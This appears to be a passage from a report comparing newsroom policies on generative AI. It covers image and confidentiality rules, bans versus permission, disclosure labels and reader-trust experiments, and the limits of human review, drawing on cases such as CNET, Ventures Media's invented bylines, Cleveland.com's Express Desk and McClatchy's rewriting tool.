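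The Wall Street Journal's test is the most permissive, because it depends only on the author's relation to the argument. There is a reasonable case for it on an opinion page. Readers of a column by a famous investor want to know what he thinks about the economy, and politicians and executives have long put their names to columns that aides drafted. The test would also clear Hausmann, and probably Ellis and Tarnawsky. It is a weaker guide to policy on the Journal's news pages, since the paper runs its opinion section separately.

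A sixth case from the same months shows the weakness of this test. The novelist Alex Preston used an AI tool on his own draft of a book review for the New York Times. The tool added material from a Guardian review of the same book, including some of its wording, and Preston did not notice. The Times ended its relationship with him. A rule about wording, like that of the Financial Times, would have stopped this. A rule about genuine views would not have, since Preston's opinion of the novel may have been entirely his own.

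The five standards give very different results for the same case. Hausmann's condensed draft would be acceptable to the Journal and perhaps to Are Media, would break the rules of the Financial Times and Crikey, and would be arguable at the Herald. The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) at least states that it covers contributors as well as staff, though how well such rules reach freelancers in practice is a separate problem. Someone who writes for several papers cannot rely on a general sense of what the profession allows, because the profession has not agreed on a standard.

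### Images and audio

Rules on pictures are stricter and more uniform than rules on text. AP's 2023 standards, as Barrett set them out, forbid using generative AI to add or remove any element of a photograph, video or audio recording, which extended an existing prohibition to a new tool. A news photograph is a record of what was in front of the camera, so one invented face makes it false. Text has never been a record in that sense, because reporters always select and rephrase, and readers expect exact wording only inside quotation marks.

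AP's wording also deals sensibly with software that uses AI without adding invented content, since a program that reduces grain in a dark picture does not necessarily add or subtract an element. GroundUp has a simpler rule and applies no AI filters to photographs. That rule is easier to explain to a photographer, but harder to follow as camera makers build more AI into their cameras.

Most organisations make exceptions for images that nobody could mistake for a record of real events. AP allows an AI-generated image when the image is itself the subject of the story, with a label in the caption. In 2023 the Financial Times ruled out photorealistic AI images but was willing to explore AI in infographics and diagrams, and it exempted artists' illustrations from the policy. Poynter's (2025) ethics toolkit gives newsrooms options ranging from a ban on all AI image-making to conditional use with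 disclosure. The sensible test is whether a reader could mistake the image for evidence, which is not a risk with an explanatory diagram.

Broadcasters are also concerned that AI can copy a presenter's voice. CBC permits such copying only to show how the technology works, and only with the consent of both the Standards Office and the person whose voice is copied. It also continues to blur or silhouette confidential sources rather than give them an artificial face or voice. Viewers can tell that a blurred source's identity is being hidden, but a synthetic face would show them a person who does not exist.

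None of these rules stops a newsroom from publishing a fake made by someone else. In May 2026 the Telegraph, the Sun, the Daily Mail and several other outlets reported that Thai policemen had gone undercover in drag to catch a drug dealer. No journalist had used a forbidden tool, but the picture published with the story was a photograph that someone had altered with AI to add the costumes and a female dancer.

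In its 2023 standards, AP tells staff to check incoming material by identifying the original source, running a reverse image search and looking for similar reports in trusted media. The Thai picture would have passed at least the first check, because it came from the Facebook page of a real police station, and it would have begun to pass the third as more papers ran the story. That left AP's instruction not to use material if there is "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. A phone call to the police station was the obvious way to settle the doubt here. AI can also help with such checks. Fries told Chen that AFP uses software to detect deepfakes, but that a journalist must make the final judgement even when the software flags a fake.

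### Confidential material

Newsrooms worry about what reporters enter into AI tools as well as what the tools produce. When a reporter pastes a leaked document into a public chatbot, the provider receives a copy, which it may keep, use for training, or have to hand to a court. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as evidence in the New York Times' copyright suit against the company. A reporter who had promised a source to delete everything could not have done so for anything entered into an ordinary ChatGPT account.

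Rules on sharing confidential material with AI tools vary in strength. In 2023 AP urged staff not to put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools, which is more advice than prohibition. CBC goes further and bars staff from giving confidential or unpublished content to generative AI tools for any reason. Future's task list allows AI analysis of large data sets only if the data are already public.

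CBC's version shows how a confidentiality rule can override a list of permitted tasks. Transcription is among the most widely accepted uses of AI in journalism, but a recorded interview is unpublished by definition, and so is a draft that needs proofreading. Read literally, the rule would forbid both tasks whenever the tool counts as generative AI, although the newsroom might consider neither a threat to accuracy.

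Newsrooms usually protect confidential material by approving specific tools. A newsroom can negotiate a contract that forbids the provider to keep its material or train on it, or can run a model on its own machines. OpenAI said that the 2025 court order did not affect its Enterprise customers, so the type of account mattered. Reporters still have to judge what to put into an approved tool. A contract may be adequate protection for a routine interview with a mayor but inadequate for documents that could send a source to prison. The safest rule is to keep such documents out of outside AI services altogether.

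### Bans and permission

One argument for a ban is that permitted uses of AI can easily turn into prohibited ones. The Danish newspaper Berlingske allowed AI for research and summaries but not for producing articles. In May 2026, one of its journalists tried to use an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article. The tool never received the article and invented quotations and sources, which appeared in a section of the published story. Berlingske's editor-in-chief said that this broke two rules, the ban on AI writing and the requirement that a journalist process AI output. If Berlingske had also banned AI summaries, the journalist would have had no reason to open the tool.

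The best argument against a ban is that it changes what people admit more reliably than what they do. Editors usually cannot tell whether a writer used AI to proofread, and Tarnawsky lost four articles because she described her own use, which gives other Crikey contributors a reason to stay silent. Bans also conflict with existing habits. A survey by Nikkei and Scope, which White lists, found that 95 percent of publishers in Japan use AI daily. Defenders of bans can answer that newsrooms also forbid plagiarism, although they catch only some of it, and that a clear rule gives editors grounds to act when they discover a case. This defense is much stronger for invented quotations than for spelling corrections, which do readers no harm that would justify the penalty.

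Those who favour permission argue that staff will use AI anyway and will use it better if they can discuss it openly. Tess Jeffers, head of newsroom AI and data at the Wall Street Journal, told CJR that it had been important "to lead with excitement rather than fear". Permission also lets a newsroom use tools as they improve, and editors don't have to investigate minor uses such as fixing punctuation. AP's experience gives this view some support, since over three years it moved from experiments to a broad list of permitted uses while still requiring human review.

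However, the safety of a permitted use depends on how well staff check the output, and checking takes time that the tools are supposed to save. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), which draws on interviews with 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure. In July 2026 the British news brand Bristol Live published a Facebook post that still ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines. If nobody noticed that offer, a subtle change of meaning in the same post would very likely have gone unnoticed too.

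Both arguments are stronger for some uses than for others, which is a reason to avoid a single rule. A ban works well where someone can check the result against a fixed original and one failure does serious harm. Altered photographs and quotations meet both conditions, so Ars Technica's later ban on using AI to extract or summarise material for attribution is easier to defend than Crikey's ban on everything. Permission is the better choice for headlines, translations and grammar, as long as someone in the newsroom has the time and language skills to compare the output with the original.

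## Disclosure to readers and viewers

Newsrooms can disclose their staff's use of AI to readers, viewers or listeners in a label, a byline, a note or a general policy page. Most newsroom policies call for disclosure but leave the form open, and the form determines how much the audience can learn.

### Forms of disclosure

The most general form of disclosure is a page describing an organisation's overall use of AI. OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* collects examples, including a "No AI" statement in which reporters at the Philly Plain Dealer explain why they oppose the technology. A policy page can cover uses too small to mention in an article, such as spell-checking. But few people who reach a story through a shared link will look for the page, and those who do can't learn from it whether AI was used in that story.

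A label on an article, picture or summary can tell readers that AI was used. The Wall Street Journal's AI-made summaries, for example, state that an AI tool created them and an editor checked them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that readers often ignore or misread generic labels such as "This article was created using AI", which explain neither what the software did nor who checked it. Labels also disappear when people copy a picture or paste a text elsewhere. Quebec's press council, the Conseil de presse du Québec, therefore wants the label built into the content and, as far as possible, inseparable from it. C2PA, a voluntary industry standard, takes a similar approach, using cryptographic metadata to record where a file came from and how it has changed.

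Some outlets publish a note on method that identifies the task AI was used for. The Saturday Paper ran one with Jo Tarnawsky's article, and AP puts one under its Spanish translations to explain that an editor used a generative AI tool.

Bylines can also signal AI use. After errors came to light in its AI-written explainers in 2023, CNET changed their byline to "CNET Money" and made the AI notice more prominent, according to Tobitt. A byline is the least explicit form of disclosure because readers have to know what the desk's name means.

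Writers also disclose their use of AI to editors, and every public disclosure depends on this internal one. In 2025, a freelancer used AI on a summer reading list that King Features sold to newspapers. He did not tell the company, so neither King Features nor the papers could have labelled the list. The Financial Times announced in 2023 that it would keep an internal register of its newsroom experiments with AI, which at least gives editors a record to consult.

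### Thresholds in nine newsrooms

Suppose a reporter interviews a farmer in Polish. Software transcribes the recording, and an AI tool translates the transcript into English. The reporter writes the article herself, quoting from the translation, and an editor picks one of five headlines suggested by a chatbot. The story is AI-assisted rather than AI-generated because a person drafted it. Newsrooms differ on whether they would tell readers about this use of AI.

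| Organisation | When it tells the audience | Would this story need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| AP | AI illustrations; AI translations of finished stories | Probably not |
| Reuters | Promised robust disclosure in 2023, without a threshold | Unclear |
| AFP | Rules out AI-generated content, which leaves only assistance | Unclear |
| BBC | When the output of generative AI appears in its content (2023 principles) | Yes, for the headline and the quotations |
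| CBC | Any "AI-generated" content, before the audience sees or hears it (2023) | Yes, read literally |
| New York Times | "Substantial" use of generative AI | Probably not |
| Guardian | "Significant" elements generated by AI (2023); any AI-generated or AI-assisted content, according to OpenNews | Arguable under the 2023 wording, yes under the broader one |
| Financial Times | General promise of openness with readers (2023) | Unclear |
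| Wall Street Journal | AI summaries attached to articles | Unclear, as the practice concerns summaries |

The key words in these policies measure different things. CBC's "generated" refers to where the content came from, so a ten-word headline counts as much as a long article. The New York Times's "substantial" refers to the extent of the use, and it is unclear whether three small uses would together count as substantial. The Guardian's "significant" could mean long or important, and a headline might meet only the second meaning because it is short but is the part most people read.

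AP explained its own threshold for disclosure more fully when it began translating stories with AI. A translation "can represent a considerable change to a story", according to *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. AP was referring to finished articles, but its reasoning applies at least as well to the farmer's words, because a mistranslated quotation would attribute to him something he did not say.

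Two bodies outside the nine have rules that apply more clearly to the example. The Quebec press council requires identification of text, images and sound that AI has "substantially" generated, which would exempt an article that a person wrote. Apple lets publishers on its news service use AI for headlines, research, editing or reporting without noting it, provided that a journalist composed the article and vetted all the information. This rule exempts the headline, but it exempts the translation only if somebody vetted it. Apple still strongly encourages publishers to explain how they used AI.

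Apple's condition matches the actual risk most closely. Under several of the nine policies, the headline is the most likely reason for a label, although an editor can check it against the story in seconds. The translation is riskier because an English-speaking editor cannot spot errors in it. A threshold based on checking would handle both sensibly. The newsroom would leave the headline unlabelled and tell readers that software had translated the quotations, unless a Polish speaker had compared them with the recording. Newsrooms in the European Union must also consider Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers disclosure of AI-generated content and deepfakes and took effect on 2 August 2026, as The Desk (2026) notes.

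### Invented journalists at Ventures Media

In the summer of 2025, fact-checkers at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT found that several Belgian magazines had published AI-generated articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. The magazines, which include the Belgian editions of Elle and Marie Claire, belong to Ventures Media. According to The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines*, two invented writers, Marta Peeters and Sophie Vermeulen, accounted for more than half of the articles on Elle's website from March to May. At Psychologies, 44 of the 46 online articles published in June appeared under the name Femke. *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (journalist.be, 2025), a report by the Flemish journalists' association, puts the number of AI-generated articles in the hundreds.

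VRT mostly followed clues about the authors. Vermeulen's portrait came from a website that generates faces, and her email address was fake. EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* recounts that archived pages showed another name for one author, with the same face.

The invented bylines were worse than a missing label, which only omits information, because they falsely told readers that a particular person had written the article and could answer for it. Femke's was the most serious case. The magazine presented her as a psychologist, a protected title in Belgium, and her articles referred to "my practice". Readers could have acted on advice they believed came from someone with clinical training.

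Ventures Media called the articles part of a "test" and admitted it had been wrong to present Femke as a psychologist. After VRT's questions, it put a disclaimer under the articles: "This content was generated with the help of AI." It had first claimed that its editorial team had proofread and edited them, but it removed that statement. The remaining disclaimer is weak because "with the help of" suggests a human writer who had some assistance, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone checked the advice.

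### Cleveland.com's Express Desk

Cleveland.com, the website of the Plain Dealer in Ohio, was far more open. In January 2026 it set up an AI "rewrite desk", modelled on the old desks where journalists turned notes phoned in by reporters into prose. A reporter sends notes and quotations to an editor, who has an AI tool draft the article, reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check. Oremus and Nover (2026) report in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* that the reporter's name appears beside the words "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note at the bottom explains that AI tools assisted and staff reviewed the article. The site had previously used a "Staff Reports" byline with an AI note at the end, which Cleveland Scene praised as clear labelling.

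CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) gives a different account of the byline. The desk shares it only when the reporter did minimal work, such as forwarding a press release. Otherwise the reporter's name stands alone, even if AI drafted the text. The editor, Chris Quinn, compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers don't disclose using.

The comparison to a spreadsheet is partly fair. Hannah Drown, a reporter who uses the desk, says she still outlines the story and decides what the news is, and a byline has always given credit for reporting as well as prose. But a spreadsheet does not choose the words or decide which fact leads the story, and readers who see a reporter's name alone will assume the reporter did both. Under the practice CJR describes, the byline would signal AI most clearly on rewritten press releases, where readers have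 the least reason to care who wrote the sentences.

In September 2026 the system produced a false byline when the site published an Express Desk story about a county law director's departure under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, one of its government reporters. Durbin was on her honeymoon and said that she "did not write or review a word of it", as Dupré reported in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (2026). The site removed her name and said in a correction that it had added a reporter's byline in error. Quinn called this "a simple mistake" and attributed it to a miscommunication between editors, in a reply reproduced in Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026).

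Quinn had earlier told Oremus and Nover that both a reporter and an editor review every AI-drafted story, but the reporter named on this one had not reviewed it. Dynamics of Writing, a blog on journalism teaching, argues that the damage extends to the paper's other work, because readers who trusted a familiar name must now wonder whether that person wrote the article. The mistake shows that the desk could publish under a reporter's name without the reporter's knowledge, though a single case is weak evidence of a wider problem.

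The NewsGuild has since announced, in October's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), that unionised staff at two other Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, wanted their names off stories featuring an AI tool from the papers' owner, USA TODAY Co. Readers learn very little from a missing byline, though, unless they know why it is missing.

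### Experiments on labels and trust

Prajod and colleagues tested whether a more detailed label helps or hurts. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the answers of 34. Each person read 12 short news articles, in three sessions of four. ChatGPT had produced the articles from real news stories, some with slight changes and others with substantial new text. Nobody saw a label in the first session. In the other two, 16 participants saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and 18 saw a detailed one. The detailed label described what the AI had done and the human editors' review of the article, and included an address for reporting errors.

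Participants then rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, each on a scale of 1 to 5, and the three ratings were added to give a trust score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Average result | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
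| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label did not visibly lower trust. The detailed label lowered trust in lifestyle articles by about three quarters of a point, roughly 6 percent of the scale's range, but did not change trust in political articles. Its effect on subscriptions was larger. When articles that AI had largely written carried a detailed label, only 4 of 18 participants would subscribe, compared with 17 of 34 without a label. Participants checked sources more with either label, but they cited interest in the topic more often than distrust as the reason.

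These results are suggestive at best. The sample was small and drawn from one campus. The session without labels always came first, so boredom or practice may account for some of the change between sessions. Comparing the two label groups avoids that problem, but the groups had only 16 and 18 people. The detailed labels also described a larger role for AI. On lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed label added content structuring and fact-check suggestions. Readers may have objected to AI's larger role rather than to the detail.

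The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants because those six had not noticed or read the label in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to read it. The share of people who overlook or skip the label would surely be higher in ordinary reading.

Earlier trials mostly tested labels for fully AI-generated content and found a more general penalty. In the research that Prajod and colleagues review, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Researchers in one trial concluded that people took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. In another trial, readers trusted labelled articles less but still judged them accurate and fair. Listing the sources behind each article reduced the penalty.

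The pattern extends beyond news. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) describes 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI at work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. In all 13, those who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who did not. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect. In the last experiment, however, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

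### The disclosure dilemma

Audiences say they want disclosure. OpenNews cites a 2025 University of Minnesota survey in which 52 percent of 1,128 respondents called it "very important" that newsrooms disclose using AI to write articles, even when humans had verified the information. Yet a label can make the same audiences trust the article less. Readers usually cannot recognise AI text unaided, so an outlet that stays silent keeps the trust that an honest competitor loses. Each outlet therefore has a reason not to label, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

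Some simple arithmetic shows what would change this. Suppose that labelling a story costs an outlet an amount of trust *c*, that exposure of an unlabelled story costs *e*, and that the probability of exposure is *p*. An outlet that cared only about its own reputation would label the story when

*c* < *p* × *e*

If exposure of unlabelled AI use did ten times as much damage as a label, labelling would reduce the expected damage only where the chance of exposure was above 10 percent. A newsroom can change this calculation by making labels less damaging, or by limiting them to uses where it has stronger reasons to disclose. Outsiders can change it by making exposure more likely.

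The argument holds only if a loss of trust is bad, which is not always the case. If AI-written articles contain more errors, readers who trust them less are using the label as they should. Reluctance to subscribe can also be a reasonable judgement about value. One participant told Prajod and colleagues that they saw no need to subscribe to an outlet that made most of its articles with AI, because "I can just get the news myself". The penalty is unfair only when it exceeds the real difference in quality, as it did for the human-written headlines that lost credibility only because of a label.

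### More detail, fewer labels and the cost of exposure

More detailed labels could help if readers wrongly assume that no human was involved. In the campus experiment, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version, but only the detailed version lowered trust and subscriptions. The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. A list of sources gives readers something to check, while a list of the AI's tasks mainly gives them more to worry about. OpenNews also cites a 2026 study suggesting that an outlet gains credibility by stating that it will not publish AI text without rigorous verification and editing. Without an effect size, this gain is hard to weigh against the losses in the other trials. An outlet can also make such a promise without keeping it, as Ventures Media's deleted claim about its editorial team showed.

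Layered labels are a sensible compromise. Everyone would see a short note that AI was used, and curious readers could follow a link to find out how. Eight of the 11 people who preferred the one-line version suggested something like this, although nobody in the experiment tried it.

Labelling only high-stakes uses would reduce the number of labels and might make readers more likely to notice those that remain. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which audiences accepted AI more readily for weather summaries and sports results than for investigations or opinion. For routine tasks, people also tended to prefer a general policy statement to a label on every article. But the outlet decides which uses count as high-stakes, and it has an interest in keeping that category small. The Wall Street Journal, for example, saw no need to tell readers about AI's part in the Druckenmiller column. Any such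 rule needs a list of uses that always require a label, which could reasonably include translated quotations, synthetic voices and AI-written health advice.

The campus experiment is somewhat encouraging because the detailed label did not lower trust in political articles. If larger trials confirm this, newsrooms could label their most serious work without losing much trust.

Schilke and Reimann's last experiment supports the common advice that it is better to admit to using AI than to be caught, as Ventures Media was. But disclosure does not protect a newsroom from people who object to the use itself. Cleveland.com labelled its AI stories and explained them in letters to readers, and journalists across the United States still condemned it. Quinn says that local readers were mostly appreciative, which would matter more to the paper, though that is the editor's own account.

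Fear of exposure also influences outlets only when exposure is likely. In the Elle case, VRT had AI-generated faces and a dead email address as clues. A magazine that published the same articles under real employees' names would have left far fewer clues. The threat of exposure therefore gives an outlet a strong reason not to invent journalists, but only a weak reason to label a machine-written article published under a real reporter's name.

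## Human review before publication

The Wall Street Journal tells readers of its AI summaries that an editor has checked them, and Ventures Media briefly made a similar claim about its AI-generated articles. Both were promising human review, meaning that a journalist checks AI output before publication. Most policies use the term so loosely that it could mean anything from skimming the text to phoning everyone mentioned in it.

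### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose an AI tool turns the minutes of a council meeting into a short article. According to the article, councillors voted 7–2 to close a library, and the council leader called the decision "painful but necessary". A reviewer could check the article at three levels.

The quickest form of review is reading for sense. The reviewer needs only the text, and looks for contradictions, clumsy phrases and obvious nonsense. This would have caught the chatbot's offer of more headlines at the end of Bristol Live's Facebook post. It would not have revealed that the vote was actually 6–3, because the reported result was also plausible.

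Checking against the source takes longer because the reviewer has to, for example, look up a vote in the minutes or find a quotation in a recording. The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, has an unusually concrete rule that requires staff to listen to the audio again and check the quotations when software has transcribed an interview. The Canadian Press, a news agency, sets a broader standard. Its editor-in-chief told Patterson and Tailleur, for *AI in Canadian newsrooms*, that "every word needs to be checked and verified".

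The slowest way to check a draft is to repeat the reporting, for example by asking councillors who attended a meeting whether the minutes are right. Only this method can catch a mistake in the source. Newsrooms seldom use it for a routine story, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

Most policies use one word for all three levels. But France Médias Monde (2025), the French international broadcaster, separates some of the work by requiring "review, verification and editorial validation" before it publishes any AI content. It sums up the process as "Human > Machine > Human", meaning that a person decides to use AI and a person approves the result.

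AI output is easier to check when the reviewer already has the source text. Reviewers can compare AP's AI translations, summaries and headlines with the finished article. To check a chatbot's answer about what a politician believes, they first have to find the relevant speech.

### What ten newsrooms require

For some of the nine organisations, the available wording comes from other people's accounts. Wishart, the standards editor at AFP, described its 2023 rules in *AI generates fresh challenges for journalists*. The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023) reported Reuters's framework, and Broadcast, a British trade magazine, covered the BBC's refreshed guidelines. World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025) summarised the guidelines that CBC published on 25 November 2025. InPublishing quoted the New York Times's principles, and Roush (2025) quoted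 the Wall Street Journal's explanation to readers. Bloomberg is a useful tenth case because its head of standards, Laura Zelenko, described its rule to CJR in July 2026.

| Organisation | Requirement | Who reviews | What they must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | A journalist reviews all AI output | Translation staff for Spanish versions, an editor for headlines, a journalist for summaries (in its first experiments) | Left to the reviewer, who edits "as necessary" |
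| Reuters | "Rigorous oversight" | Newsroom editors | Not specified |
| AFP | Check everything that generative AI produces | Not specified | Everything, by no stated method |
| BBC | Human oversight and editorial approval | Not specified, though a senior editorial figure must answer for AI use in independent productions | Not specified, but with a warning about bias |
| CBC | A CBC journalist vets everything before publication | Journalists and their senior managers | Facts and compliance with CBC's standards |
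| New York Times | Start from facts that journalists have vetted, then review | Editors | The facts that go in, and the result |
| Guardian | Active human control | Not specified | Not specified |
| Financial Times | Human oversight of summaries (2023) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wall Street Journal | A check of each summary | An editor | The summary, which the tool draws from the article |
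| Bloomberg | Nothing published without human oversight | Each journalist answers for every word they publish | Not specified |

Only AP matched particular staff to particular tasks. According to MediaPost's summary, the later version of AP's rules requires review by "a journalist" without further detail.

The New York Times has the most useful rule about what to check, which is that a model may work only from facts journalists have already vetted. Because the vetting happens before anyone opens an AI tool, the reviewer can compare the output with those facts. The rule also excludes the riskiest use, which is asking a model for facts and then checking only whether the answer sounds plausible.

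"Oversight", the most common term in these rules, is weaker than "review". An editor can oversee a system by testing it once and checking occasional samples, while review means that someone reads the item. Bloomberg's rule would permit either approach. Patterson and Tailleur list Bloomberg's inaccurate AI summaries among the errors that have made Canadian editors cautious.

Reuters checks both individual outputs and the tools that produce them. In 2023 its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told staff that "autonomous news content" was a long-standing and essential practice at the agency. Nobody has time to read an alert that must go out within a second of a company's results, so the newsroom has to do all the checking when it builds and tests the software. For generative AI, Reuters told Brunswick Review in 2025 that a person checks the output "before it goes out". A committee chaired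 by the editor-in-chief also meets monthly to test the tools against the agency's standards, and Reuters can shut a tool off, its head of product, Jane Barrett, told CJR. In undated answers to staff published by Talking Biz News, the agency said it also planned to have journalists log each use of AI and an editor monitor the log. With such a log, editors would know which passages need a source check.

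Newsrooms cannot review the output of some products in advance. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) exempts chatbot answers from advance review if the newsroom builds in safeguards, uses verified material and monitors the tool regularly. The former AI director of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email of complaint. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, because a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. Regular checks of a random sample of answers would provide much better evidence.

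### CNET, Politiken, the New York Times and McClatchy

CNET had editors review its AI-drafted personal finance explainers before publishing them. After outsiders found mistakes in January 2023, it rechecked all 77 and corrected 41. Many of the errors were small, such as an incomplete company name, but one article gave the interest earned in a year on a $10,000 deposit at 3 percent as $10,300, which is the final balance. The correct figure is $300. An editor reading for sense could easily miss this error because the sentence is fluent and the number looks familiar, but the fact check also failed to catch it, though that required only simple arithmetic.

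In May 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box that came from the wrong AI tool and that nobody had checked. Both the restriction on tools and the requirement for review had failed. The case provides little evidence about how well reviewers spot errors, but it shows that a newsroom needs some way to stop unreviewed material from being published. For instance, a publishing system could block an AI-drafted item until a named editor approves it.

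The New York Times published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre even though its newsroom had reporters, editors and a clear written principle. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) notes that the article's author was the Times's Canada bureau chief, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The source check failed, as the Times admits in the editor's note that Willison (2026) reproduces. Comparing the quotation with the speech quoted in the corrected article would have exposed the problem.

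The use also conflicted with the Times's rule that work with AI must start from facts a journalist has vetted, because the quotation came from the tool. The false words stayed in the article for more than two weeks, although they were attributed to one of Canada's best-known politicians. The paper told Futurism that its own journalists follow separate guidelines from freelancers and have a set of approved AI tools, but approving a tool does not verify the individual answers it gives.

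The strongest case against relying on human review comes from McClatchy, an American newspaper chain. Its "Content Scaling Agent" rewrites reporters' finished stories for different audiences. A company negotiator assured the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the error. The Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR describes as an apparent breach of company policy.

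McClatchy disputes this account. Its head of local news, Greg Farmer, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. But unclear attribution is a serious fault in a story about sexual assault, because it can attribute one woman's account to another and give the accused grounds to attack both.

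The Bee appears to have chosen the right reviewers, since the reporters who had gathered the material knew it best. Their check against the source still failed. CJR suggests this was because the tool gave reporters the extra job of searching for mistakes they would never have made themselves. A reporter who has interviewed several women is unlikely to confuse them while writing, but may miss the same mistake in a smooth paraphrase of a familiar story because they see what they expect to see. The Bee's AI-written evening roundups have also mixed up days of the week, an error that reviewers could have caught by checking a calendar.

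The Daily Beast had a similar experience with a simpler product. An error got through the safeguards in its trial of AI-written 150-word news summaries, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### Fifty stories in a day

A model can draft an article in seconds, so the time available for checking limits how much a newsroom can safely publish. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles under a single name on the business site Quartz on 8 October, on subjects ranging from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources, and Waugh estimated that the reporter was likely producing around 20,000 words a day.

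Someone who publishes 50 stories in an eight-hour day, without a break, has 9.6 minutes for each. The Quartz articles would average about 385 words, which most adults can read in under two minutes, so one person could read them all for sense but could not check them all against their sources. If a story contains ten facts and each takes one minute to look up, the check alone takes ten minutes, which leaves no time to choose a subject, run the tool or write a headline. Rewriting another outlet's article makes the check quicker because the source is already open, but the copy then repeats any error in the original.

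The same problem existed at larger scale in 2023, when News Corp Australia was reportedly using generative AI to produce 3,000 local articles a week with small teams (Euronews, 2023). Checking each article for ten minutes would take 500 hours a week, the full working time of more than 12 people. Many of the articles covered weather, fuel prices and traffic. For subjects like these, testing the data feed thoroughly makes more sense than reading every item, and newsrooms already tested feeds this way for automated earnings reports.

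A simple formula shows how volume and review interact. If a newsroom publishes *N* drafts, each draft contains *r* errors on average, and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, then

published errors = *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the last term.

| Situation | Drafts a day (*N*) | Errors per draft (*r*) | Share caught (*c*) | Published errors a day |
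|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small desk with time to check | 10 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Five times the output, equally careful checks | 50 | 0.2 | 80% | 2 |
| Five times the output, hurried checks | 50 | 0.2 | 50% | 5 |
| The same, with a model that makes half as many errors | 50 | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 |

Output grows fivefold between the first row and the third, but published errors grow more than twelvefold because hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The newsroom in the last row uses a model that is twice as accurate, yet it still publishes six times as many errors as the small desk.

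The formula also shows why we can learn little about review from corrections alone. CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles, so at least 0.53 errors per article survived editing on average. If its editors had caught half of all errors, the drafts must have contained at least one each on average. If they had caught 80 percent, the drafts must have contained nearly three. These failures would need different remedies, but the published record is the same. To tell them apart, a newsroom has to keep the original drafts and count what its editors changed.

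Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because two people who both read for sense tend to miss the same errors. An invented quotation that sounds right to the first will probably sound right to the second. Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of errors would together miss only 4 percent if they missed errors independently. It is usually better to have one person check the source than to have another person read the text.

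### Over-reliance on fluent output

The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on how much they trust the tool. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output despite prior knowledge or available evidence that should have raised doubts. The most relevant experiments studied office work outside newsrooms.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. They had more reason to trust their tool, and they followed it even when it was wrong. In the formula, *r* fell, but *c* fell further.

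Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, is closer to what happened at McClatchy. In one task, consultants combined a spreadsheet with notes from interviews, and the researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI got the task right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used AI. The AI users had the interview notes in front of them, just as the Bee's reporters had their own reporting.

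None of these people were editors, who are trained to doubt what they read, and an experienced fact-checker might do considerably better. The AI systems are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer factual errors, so reviewers have fewer to catch, but if the recruiters' behaviour is typical, reviewers may also become less alert to the errors that remain. An editor who has read 200 clean summaries in a row will find it hard to read the next one as carefully as those in the first week.

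### The case for human review

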